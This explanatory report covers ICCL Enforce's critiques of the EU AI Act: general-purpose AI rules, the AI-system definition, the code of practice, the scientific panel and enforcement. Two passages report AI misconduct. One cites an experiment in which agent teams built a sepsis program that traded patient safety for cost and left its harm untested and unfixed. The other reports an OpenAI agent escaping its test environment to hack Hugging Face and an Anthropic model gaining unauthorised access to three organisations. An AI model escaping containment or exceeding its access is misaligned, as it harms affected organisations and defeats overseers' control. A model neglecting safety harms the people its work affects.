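# ICCL Enforce's analyses of the EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose AI

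## ICCL Enforce and how the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages that run until August 2028. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation in Dublin, has commented on the law since it was a draft. Its criticism centres on AI with no fixed purpose, the tests that decide which systems face strict rules, and the authorities that have to enforce those rules.

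### ICCL, its Enforce unit and Kris Shrishak

ICCL is a non-profit that has operated since 1976, as it notes in *How you can help*. For most of that time it worked on non-technical issues. In the European AI Fund's *Interview with ICCL*, staff members Johnny Ryan and Kris Shrishak recalled its campaigns to legalise homosexuality, divorce and contraception in Ireland, and its push for police reform during the conflict in Northern Ireland.

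Enforce is the ICCL unit that works on data and AI law. When it launched, Irish Legal News reported in *New ICCL unit to take on Big Tech* that it would investigate technology companies, advise legislators and bring court cases. According to the article, it already had litigation under way in four member states, including Ireland, and before the EU's highest court. Its targets include public bodies. ICCL's website says Enforce litigates against tech firms, the industry's standards bodies and "enforcers that fail to act against them".

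The unit's AI work also covers issues outside the AI Act. In early 2024, according to ICCL's own list, it joined other organisations in asking competition authorities to examine Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and similar deals. Later that year, in its own name, it warned the Commission about industry influence on the Act's scientific panel and made a submission on the Act's bans.

Shrishak leads the work on the AI Act and came to it from computer science. As a doctoral candidate at the Technical University of Darmstadt, he worked on applied cryptography, privacy technology and network security, according to his RIPE Labs author page. The speciality listed on his ICCL profile includes cryptography "that allows computing on encrypted data". He signed ICCL's 2021 and 2022 letters as Technology Fellow and its July 2024 submission as ICCL Enforce Senior Fellow. His profiles at the Irish Human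 Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) and Tech Policy Press also give the senior title. Because those two profiles are undated and the ICCL profile lists nothing after April 2024, it is unclear from them whether he still held the post in late 2026.

### From data protection to AI

ICCL's interest in the AI Act grew out of its quarrel with Irish regulators over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since May 2018. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across borders answers mainly to the data protection authority of the country where it has its main EU base. For much of the technology industry, that country is Ireland. The Irish Times, in *Ireland is ‘worst bottleneck’ for enforcing EU data privacy law*, named Google, Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Twitter among the companies with European headquarters in Dublin. If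 the Irish regulator is slow, enforcement is therefore slow for people in every member state. Ryan joined ICCL to work on this problem, and said in its announcement (ICCL, 2020) that "what happens in Dublin has global consequence".

ICCL became known in this field for the figures it published next. *Europe’s enforcement paralysis* (2021) reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland's Data Protection Commission were still unresolved, and that Spain's authority was producing ten times as many draft decisions on a smaller budget. *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) counted only eight finalised Irish decisions in big investigations since 2018. It also found that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, had overruled the Irish regulator in 67% of its decisions on investigations and demanded tougher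 sanctions. The low count of decisions is stronger evidence than the 67% figure, which rests on a handful of cases and would shift noticeably with one more.

With the GDPR, ICCL could only press authorities to use a law whose design was already fixed. The AI Act was still open to amendment. In February 2022 Ryan and Shrishak wrote to the Commission, in *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022), that many of the draft's problems "repeat those of GDPR enforcement". They had four in mind:

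- AI is opaque, as the Commission itself had acknowledged, and it was unclear how inspectors could investigate matters such as bias or manipulation.
- The Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, which comes to between 27 and 675 people for the whole Union. ICCL thought this far too few.
- Providers from outside the EU could shop around for a country with a lax or poorly funded authority.
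- Authorities would struggle to recruit competent experts.

Only the worry about forum-shopping depends on how the law divides responsibilities between countries. The others are about capacity, and redrafting the Act could not fix them unless governments also paid for staff. That may be why ICCL kept returning to budgets after the text was final. Its *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* (2024) called Ireland's enforcement of the GDPR "lethargic" and presented the AI Act as a chance to start again.

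All of this work reflects a distrust of self-regulation. Ryan and Shrishak said in the interview with the European AI Fund that they had little faith in it and wanted law that is "properly conceived and robustly enforced". The draft AI Act relied heavily on companies checking themselves, so it was bound to attract their attention.

### A product-safety law with extra parts

The core of the AI Act follows the method the EU uses for toys, lifts and medical devices. The provider, the company that develops a product and sells it under its own name, checks the product against legal requirements before sale, documents the result, and remains responsible for the product after sale. Market surveillance authorities can test products already on the market and order corrections or withdrawals. An AI provider's obligations depend on the risk its product poses.

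Some uses are illegal whatever the safeguards. Among the practices on the list published by Ireland's Department of Enterprise, in *EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, are:

- subliminal techniques likely to cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- untargeted scraping of facial images
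- inferring emotions at work or in education.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending law, added bans on generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate content. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for most other breaches is €15 million or 3%.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to the strictest requirements. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas such as employment, education and essential services. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 6 lets some providers in Annex III areas conclude for themselves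 that their system is not high-risk.

Lighter transparency duties apply to products such as chatbots and tools that make deepfakes, where people may not realise they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. Most other AI systems have no new obligations.

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models have a separate chapter because a model with many uses cannot be ranked by any single one. The Commission's 2021 draft had no such chapter. That October, ICCL warned in *A serious loophole in Europe’s draft AI Regulation?* (2021) that the draft's definition overlooked AI with "indeterminate uses". The final law requires every GPAI provider to meet documentation and copyright requirements, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from such models.

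In ICCL's 2022 letter, Ryan and Shrishak expressed "reservations" about whether "product liability" was the right framework for protecting fundamental rights. They did not develop the point, but it is a serious one. An engineer can measure whether a toy gives off a toxic substance, but whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on who applies, what the employer does with the scores and what the law counts as a justified difference in treatment. Product law also deals mainly with manufacturers and inspectors. ICCL pointed out that the draft gave the people affected no way to lodge a formal complaint and no right to take a provider to court.

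The final Act includes part of what ICCL asked for. Article 85 allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach. It does not include ICCL's requests that the authority be required to act within a set time and that the complainant be a party to the case.

### The difference between a model and a system

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. Suppose a company trains a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Depending on the request, it can translate a contract, write software or summarise a medical article. By itself, the model is not a finished product, because it has no user interface and no particular job to do. Under the Act, it is a GPAI model.

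A second company pays for access to that model and builds a product for HR departments. It adds a page for uploading CVs, instructions that tell the model to compare each applicant with the job description, a formula that turns the model's answers into a score, and a ranked list for the recruiter. Together, the model and these additions make an AI system with a specific purpose, which is on the Annex III list. Euronews (2025) gave CV analysis as a standard example of a high-risk use, along with evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications.

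The developer of the model must document it and give the second company enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The second company, as the provider of a high-risk system, must meet all the requirements for one. An employer that buys the tool is a "deployer" under the Act and has other duties, such as having competent staff oversee the results.

The weak point is where one company's product depends on the other's. If the tool marks down applicants with career breaks because of the text the model learned from, the company that sells the tool can see the skewed scores, but it did not choose the training data and may have no access to it. An inspector who visits only that company will find the skewed scores but not their cause.

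### Who enforces what

The same distinction determines who enforces the Act. National authorities supervise AI systems, and the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises GPAI models. In the example, a market surveillance authority in the country where the recruitment tool is on sale supervises the tool, and the AI Office supervises the language model.

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess certain products before sale. Governments are largely free to choose which regulators to appoint, although the European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2026), pointed out that the Act prescribes a role for data protection authorities in some areas. Ireland has divided the work among 15 authorities, with the new AI Office of Ireland as coordinator.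 Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can also demand the documentation of high-risk systems.

The final AI Act gives national inspectors stronger powers than the draft did. In 2022 ICCL objected that the draft left out powers that inspectors have for other products, including unannounced inspections and reverse-engineering. It wanted inspectors to be able to use such powers remotely, because visiting a building reveals little about software running in a distant data centre. Article 74 allows them to use both powers remotely.

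Two provisions cover cases involving both a model and a system. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, it can ask the European AI Office to obtain that information. If one company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise the system too. In its 2025 omnibus proposal, the Commission sought to widen the Office's authority further, as the law firm CMS explained in *Digital omnibus on AI*.

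For GPAI models, this arrangement removes the GDPR's Dublin bottleneck, since no national regulator takes the lead and the location of a company's headquarters does not decide who investigates. Zhou (2025) expects central enforcement to be more efficient, but also expects the GDPR's inconsistency to recur wherever the Act relies on national authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) likewise reports researchers' concern that enforcement could be uneven because it is still mostly decentralised. ICCL's analogy with the GDPR therefore fits recruitment tools and credit scoring better than the large language models that now attract most of the attention. But if the Commission is slow or timid in supervising GPAI models, no national authority can do so in its place.

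### The timetable

The Act's obligations start to apply in stages, and the Digital Omnibus on AI has changed some of the most important dates. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, by Müge Fazlioglu, reports that the Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025 and that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The two institutions adopted it on 8 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply.

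| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its draft |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and the Council reach a political deal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI providers start; deadline for member states to designate their authorities |
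| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over GPAI providers |
| 2 December 2026 | The two added bans start to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III start (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start (originally 2 August 2027) |

From August 2025 to August 2026, GPAI providers had legal obligations that the Commission could not yet enforce with fines. The delay for high-risk systems, by contrast, postpones the obligations themselves. CMS presented this delay as a recognition that compliance has to be technically and institutionally feasible, and Fazlioglu notes that the Act's overall structure stayed intact.

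In December 2026 the Commission already supervises the company that trained the recruitment tool's language model, while the company that uses the model to rank job applicants has another year before the high-risk rules apply.

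## AI without a fixed purpose: from the 2021 letter to the code of practice

ICCL first raised the problem of AI with no fixed purpose on 27 October 2021, thirteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ryan and Shrishak raised it in a letter to Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who became one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act.

### The letter to Benifei

The Commission's draft defined an AI system as software that can produce outputs such as content or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In the 2021 letter, which ICCL published, Ryan and Shrishak objected to two parts of this phrase. As they read it, "a given set" excluded systems whose uses nobody has fixed in advance, and "human-defined" excluded objectives that an AI system sets for itself or takes from other systems.

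Their example of indeterminate uses was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which they named only in the notes. The main text refers to a system that "has propagated extremist content". This claim was based on prompting experiments by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute. They found that GPT-3 could write extremist text on request, which is a weaker finding than the letter implies. The notes contain better evidence. GPT-3's developers had documented gender and racial bias in the model, and other researchers had extracted personal data from an earlier one.

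Ryan and Shrishak chose the self-driving car as their example of self-set objectives. The passenger picks the destination, and the car's AI adds goals such as avoiding a collision. This example is less convincing, because engineers decide that a car should avoid collisions, so a regulator could fairly call that goal human-defined.

A broader definition would not have been enough, because the draft ranked systems by their "intended purpose", which the provider states. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared fitting general-purpose AI into this scheme to putting a square peg into a round hole. The provider of a language model could name a harmless purpose and avoid the strict rules.

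Ryan and Shrishak's most ambitious amendment addressed this. They wanted an external body to assess all foreseeable uses and misuses of such a system before deployment, so that the provider could not "choose the lowest risk category as a default". They also wanted the EU's public database to list those uses. But the foreseeable uses of a language model have no obvious limit, so an assessor could work through all eight areas of Annex III and still miss a use that later causes harm.

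In November 2021 ICCL published its amendments as a side-by-side text. It warned that the amendments corrected the scope of the law "within the framework set by the Commission" and did not address that framework's problems. On 15 February 2022 it added one line saying that the Council's partial compromise "does not address the scope errors to protect rights". The Slovenian presidency's compromise of late 2021 mentioned general-purpose AI only to provide that selling such a system did not by itself bring it under the Act. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would have to comply.

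### When AI systems interact

Ryan and Shrishak's other complaint in the letter was that the draft treated each AI system in isolation, although several low-risk systems could together create a high risk. They compared this to regulating single computers while ignoring networks, but gave no real example.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence. It compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, one project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

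The teams chose savings much more often. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two other Anthropic models. In a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore could not have predicted how a team would do on one task from how it did on the other.

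The main cause in the sepsis task was that no agent took responsibility for the whole. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to try to fix it once they noticed. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the whole team a written safety specification worked best.

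The experiment supports ICCL's premise that a system made of safe parts can be unsafe, but it gives weaker support to the amendments. The agents shared a goal and a developer, so the Act would probably treat such a team as one system, which its provider would have to test as a whole even without the amendments. ICCL also worried about separate products from different companies, which Srinivasan and colleagues did not study. The gap varied so much by task and model that the general test ICCL wanted for risky combinations of low-risk systems would be hard to write. The evidence better supports ICCL's request that providers monitor how their products interact with other AI after sale.

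### Regulating models or regulating uses

By the autumn of 2022 both Parliament and the Council had proposed rules for general-purpose AI, and the debate turned to who should bear the duties. ICCL and nine other organisations, including Access Now and the Future of Life Institute, signed a joint letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). They argued that one model can underlie several hundred applications, all of which inherit its faults, and that the companies building those applications usually cannot change the model. They wanted model providers to meet all the draft's high-risk requirements, and the companies using the models to be responsible for each specific use. They called for more duties than ICCL's own letter had, but not for assessment by an outside body.

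The Council's position of December 2022 placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI, but Article 4c exempted those that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2023), a British research institute, urged negotiators to drop this exception because developers could use "a standard legal disclaimer" to give up responsibility. The exception closely resembled the self-classification that ICCL had tried to prevent.

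ChatGPT's popularity then took legislators by surprise (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). In June 2023 Parliament adopted a position with a new Article 28b on "foundation models". It would have required their providers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, check their training data, limit energy use and register the model in the EU database. This version of the law came closest to the 2021 letter, although providers would still have run the assessment themselves.

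Industry objected that this abandoned the Act's logic. In an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, business leaders complained that Parliament's text would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". DOT Europe's *Open Letter on AI Act Trilogues* (2023), sent on behalf of large internet companies, likewise defended a "risk-based approach". The case for regulating uses is that harm depends on context. The same model can suggest recipes or rank job applicants, and only the ranking can keep someone from getting a job. Rules for recruitment tools address that harm directly, while rules for the model also make the recipe app more expensive.

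The weakness of this argument is that some faults start in the model, where the maker of the recruitment tool cannot fix them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, also disputed the claim that regulating models would be unlike any other product law. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* points out that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes the models products.

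The economic think tank Bruegel took a middle position. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, which it published, welcomed rules for models but warned that imposing every duty on every provider could strengthen leading firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This objection was better than a blanket one because legislators could meet it by giving smaller providers fewer duties.

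In November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would have followed codes of conduct and published basic facts about their models. The Future of Life Institute called this a complete exemption, presumably meant to protect the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The proposal did contain obligations, but at first there would have been no sanctions for breaching them. ICCL's page on its 2021 letter has no updates after February 2022, so it does not include ICCL's view of this dispute.

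### The final rules compared with ICCL's requests

The deal of 8 December 2023 kept legal duties for models but split them into two levels. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, described the change as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. Under Article 53, every GPAI provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and test results, and give it to the authorities on request
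- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models unless the models pose systemic risk. Article 55 adds four more duties for providers of models with systemic risk: they must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and attack.

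The Act presumes a model belongs in the upper level if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common estimate of this figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, while using 17 trillion tokens would put it above. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can assign models below the threshold to the upper level.

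This threshold measures the computation used to train a model, whereas ICCL had asked about the model's possible effects. The two can differ, since a modest model used in thousands of recruitment tools may do more damage to fundamental rights than a huge one with few users. The Commission can consider the number of users when deciding whether to designate a model, but a large number does not automatically lead to designation.

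| What ICCL asked for in 2021 | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|
| Delete "for a given set of human-defined objectives" from the definition of AI | Met: the definition now refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Have an external body assess all foreseeable uses and misuses before deployment | Not met: providers assess their own models, and only those with systemic risk |
| List the foreseeable uses in a public database | Not met: the model's intended tasks appear in documentation for authorities and business customers |
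| Include interaction with other AI systems in "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | Met, in nearly the same words |
| Add a test for low-risk systems that create high risk in combination | Not met |
| Make providers consider surrounding AI systems in monitoring and documentation | Mostly met, but only for high-risk systems |

ICCL got most of the wording it wanted, but its proposals for outside scrutiny and public information failed. The new definition probably owes more to international coordination than to the 2021 letter, since it closely follows the OECD's. In *On the Brussels‑Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) welcomed the agreement between the EU and the United States on the definition. ICCL later criticised the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition as unclear.

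The environmental duties Parliament had proposed also shrank. In *Hope*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Warso and Shrishak (2024) found that GPAI providers only have to document a model's energy consumption, and can estimate it from computing power if they do not know it. The Commission may consider the energy used in training when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. Beyond that, the Act relies on voluntary codes and technical standards that the Commission had not yet requested.

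Zuzanna Warso and Shrishak argued that lawmakers had assumed AI would help the environment and had paid too little attention to the harm it does. They admitted that voluntary measures could be useful, but not as a substitute for binding law. Their reading of the Act is sound and, if anything, generous, because providers give their energy figures to the regulator on request and Article 53 does not require them to publish the figures. Their claim that there is "little evidence" for environmental benefits is more sweeping, and the article does not review that evidence.

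### The code of practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and the code of practice gives providers a detailed way to meet them. Independent experts wrote it in a process run by the AI Office, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, while the third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

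Companies that sign the safety chapter must set out in advance how they will measure risks and which risks they will not accept. They test the model before release and report the results to the AI Office. They must also decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that this means assigning four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the whole arrangement works.

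Four dangers are always on the code's mandatory list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also consider other threats, including those to fundamental rights, but puts them through the full process only if it concludes that they are systemic. Two of the harms in ICCL's 2021 notes, biased output and leaked personal data, are therefore not on the mandatory list.

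Benifei, who had received that letter, objected to a draft of the code in March 2025. He and others who had negotiated the Act told Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen that the draft confused the capabilities that put a model in the upper level with the harm it might do to society (Benifei, 2025). They asked her to reject any code that failed to protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. No comment from ICCL on the drafts could be found. ICCL's website lists its AI publications from February 2024 to April 2025, the period in which all three drafts came out, and none of them is about the drafts.

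The code brings back a limited form of outside assessment. Signatories must have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless it is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is about a workshop the AI Office held because it was unclear who counts as qualified and independent. The provider still chooses the evaluator and makes the final judgement about risk, which ICCL had wanted to take out of the provider's hands.

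Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the alternative as complying with the three chapters in some other way. But the law requires a company that does not sign to comply with Articles 53 and 55, and the company may use different methods if it can show that they work.

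Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those articles by demanding documents, testing models, ordering changes and imposing fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The AI Office may lack the staff to use these powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for GPAI supervision by 2030.

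### The scientific panel

The Office also relies on a panel of outside experts, who can warn it about systemic risks and advise on which models belong in the upper level. In ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), Shrishak and Ryan urged the Commission to keep anyone with a conflict of interest off the panel. They argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators. They added that a provider could get a decision overturned in court if the experts behind it were not impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case that March.

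The Act tells the Commission to "actively manage" conflicts of interest. ICCL thought this impossible and quoted David Michaels, a former head of US workplace safety, who said that a conflict of interest "must be eliminated". One objection is that many people who understand the most advanced models have worked with the companies that make them. ICCL replied that Europe had enough publicly funded academics, and that experts with conflicts could join the Act's advisory forum instead.

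The Commission's draft rules went some way towards this, and ICCL praised them. Its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) asked for further changes, but only some of them appear in the final text, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

- **Conflicts of interest.** The draft barred experts from having "financial or other interests" in an AI provider. The final rule is narrower and defines independence as having no job or contract with a provider, during the term of office, that could affect the expert's impartiality. ICCL wanted any declared conflict to disqualify a candidate. Instead, experts publish their interests and the panel's secretariat must "identify and manage" conflicts.
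- **Deadlines and openness.** ICCL wanted a time limit for the AI Office to answer the panel's requests for company information, and publication of its decisions. The Office now has two weeks, counted from when it has a complete request. It reports its decisions to the board of member states but does not have to publish them.
- **Trade secrets.** ICCL asked the Commission to delete references to trade secrets, because panel members are already bound to secrecy. The references stayed.

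The narrower conflict rule matters most for the problem ICCL had described. It covers academics who consult for an AI company, but apparently not those whose department receives a grant from one. An expert who left an AI company the week before appointment could also qualify.

The European Commission appointed 60 experts to its AI scientific panel in June 2026. Most work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, which links to their declarations of interest. With a full panel, 20 members must back a request for company information and 31 must vote for a formal warning about a systemic risk. These thresholds may limit the panel more than the trade-secret clauses that ICCL wanted to remove.

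### The first enforcement cases

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office used its power to demand information from GPAI providers for the first time. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. This could help, for example, the maker of a recruitment tool that cannot get answers from its model supplier.

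During tests in the summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the scientific panel contributed questions. These concerned every case in which a model had escaped, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

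Whether the Act applies to the incidents is disputed, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised this doubt. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and lawyers told Constantin that it therefore does not cover the incidents. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines on GPAI treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, well before release. ICCL's 2021 proposal would not have settled the dispute, because it required outside assessment before deployment and did not address what a model might do while its developer was still testing it.

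Others have also complained about the lack of outside assessment. In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

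## How a provider can fall outside the strict rules

Providers of AI systems also decide for themselves, before any regulator looks at their products, whether the high-risk rules apply. The provider of a recruitment or credit-scoring tool can conclude that the tool is not an "AI system", which takes it out of the Act altogether. Or the provider can accept that the tool has a use listed in Annex III but argue that it plays too small a part in decisions to count as high-risk.

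### What counts as an AI system

Under the Act, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The word "infers" separates AI from ordinary software. A payroll program applies rules that a programmer wrote, while a program trained on past hiring decisions derives its rules from those decisions. On 6 February 2025, the Commission released 13 pages of guidelines on the definition, which Backer (2025) reproduces. ICCL responded the next day with *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025).

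Its main example was logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current AI boom. The method multiplies each fact about a person by a weight learned from past cases, adds up the results, and turns the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose a hiring tool starts at −2, adds 0.3 for each year of experience and 1 for a degree, and subtracts 0.8 for a career break. An applicant with a degree and five years' experience has a total of 0.5, or a 62% chance of being a good hire. The same applicant with a career break has a total of −0.3, or a 43% chance, and would be turned away by an employer that interviews only applicants above 50%.

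The guidelines list logistic regression among the methods outside the definition, in a paragraph on systems for improving mathematical optimisation. ICCL argued that the exclusion applies only in that context. A later paragraph distinguishes between optimising how a system works and adjusting the model it uses to make decisions, and a tool that decides who gets welfare benefits does the latter. This reading is sensible but not certain to hold, because the guidelines also exclude systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The provider of a simple hiring formula could cite that passage.

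ICCL also saw a contradiction between the guidelines and the Act's Recital 12, under which a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". The guidelines state that the excluded optimisation methods can infer, but still treat them as basic data processing, partly on the grounds that a system has been in use for many years. ICCL called this reason "bizarre", and rightly, because a system's age does not change what it does to people. Banks have scored borrowers with logistic regression for decades, so the test favours old tools in an area that Annex III covers.

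Business lawyers had complaints too. Matheson's *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* called the lack of legal certainty regrettable, and Linklaters noted that "logic-based" is a poor test because all computer programs use logic. The National Law Review was more favourable, saying that leaving out simple prediction models confines the Act to AI-driven technologies. This exclusion makes sense for a sales forecast based on past averages, but an applicant rejected by a simple formula has as much interest in a fair decision as one rejected by a complex system.

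The guidelines are not binding, and ICCL hoped that regulators would reason better. In 2021, ICCL had objected to "human-defined" objectives, a different part of the definition, which legislators did change.

### The two practices ICCL wanted banned

The Act's bans also don't apply to a product outside the definition. The Commission consulted on the definition and the bans together in late 2024. In its response, *Submission on the Prohibitions under the EU AI Act* (2024), ICCL Enforce concentrated on the bans and wanted two practices prohibited: behavioural advertising, and recommender systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Annex III covers targeted job advertisements but not most other advertising or social media feeds, so without a ban, most of these systems face no strict rules.

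ICCL had investigated advertising systems and found codes that labelled people with terms such as "depression", "gambling" and "bankruptcy". Of its examples of harm, the one that best fits the Act is the use of these systems to lure gambling addicts with money troubles back to gambling, because Article 5 bans AI that exploits a person's economic situation in harmful ways. In another example, a conservative group exposed a Catholic priest with data from the dating app Grindr. This fits less well because, although it was a grave breach of privacy, it does not show that anyone manipulated his behaviour.

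For recommender systems, ICCL relied largely on the companies' own documents. TikTok's internal studies linked its system to increased anxiety and interference with sleep. According to a 2016 Facebook document, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools. Companies have little reason to exaggerate such findings, so they are good evidence of harm, but they are weaker evidence that the systems exploit a particular vulnerability, which must be shown under Article 5.

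Neither of ICCL's proposals was among the two bans that legislators added in 2026. ICCL has also relied on the existing bans in a letter about TikTok.

### The exemption and the joint statement against it

Under the Commission's 2021 draft, any system with a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, and the provider could not argue that its product was harmless. But the Council's text exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and Parliament's text counted a system as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Parliament's text, providers who thought their product posed no such risk had to notify a national authority, which had three months to respond.

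On 7 September 2023, according to AlgorithmWatch's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), 118 organisations called for a return to the original rule. The list of signatories in Amnesty International's copy of the statement includes ICCL. Their central complaint was that a company subject to the law could decide for itself whether the law applied. They predicted four consequences:

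- uncertainty about which systems are high-risk
- different interpretations in different member states
- authorities without the resources to check companies' self-assessments
- an advantage for unscrupulous developers over responsible ones.

ICCL does not seem to have published its own analysis of the exemption. None of the AI publications ICCL lists from February 2024 to April 2025 is about it, and Shrishak does not appear to have commented on it separately. But the statement matches the 2021 letter's warning about providers who choose the lowest risk category.

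The signatories overstated how objective the original rule was, since it also depended on the provider's stated purpose. The exemption added a legal way for providers to avoid the strict rules even when they admit that their product has a listed use.

### The final text

The text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider must show that the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

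- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

A provider cannot rely on any of these grounds if the system profiles people. In EU data protection law, profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their performance at work. DOT Europe had asked negotiators to count profiling as high-risk only where it has significant legal effects, but they did not include that limit.

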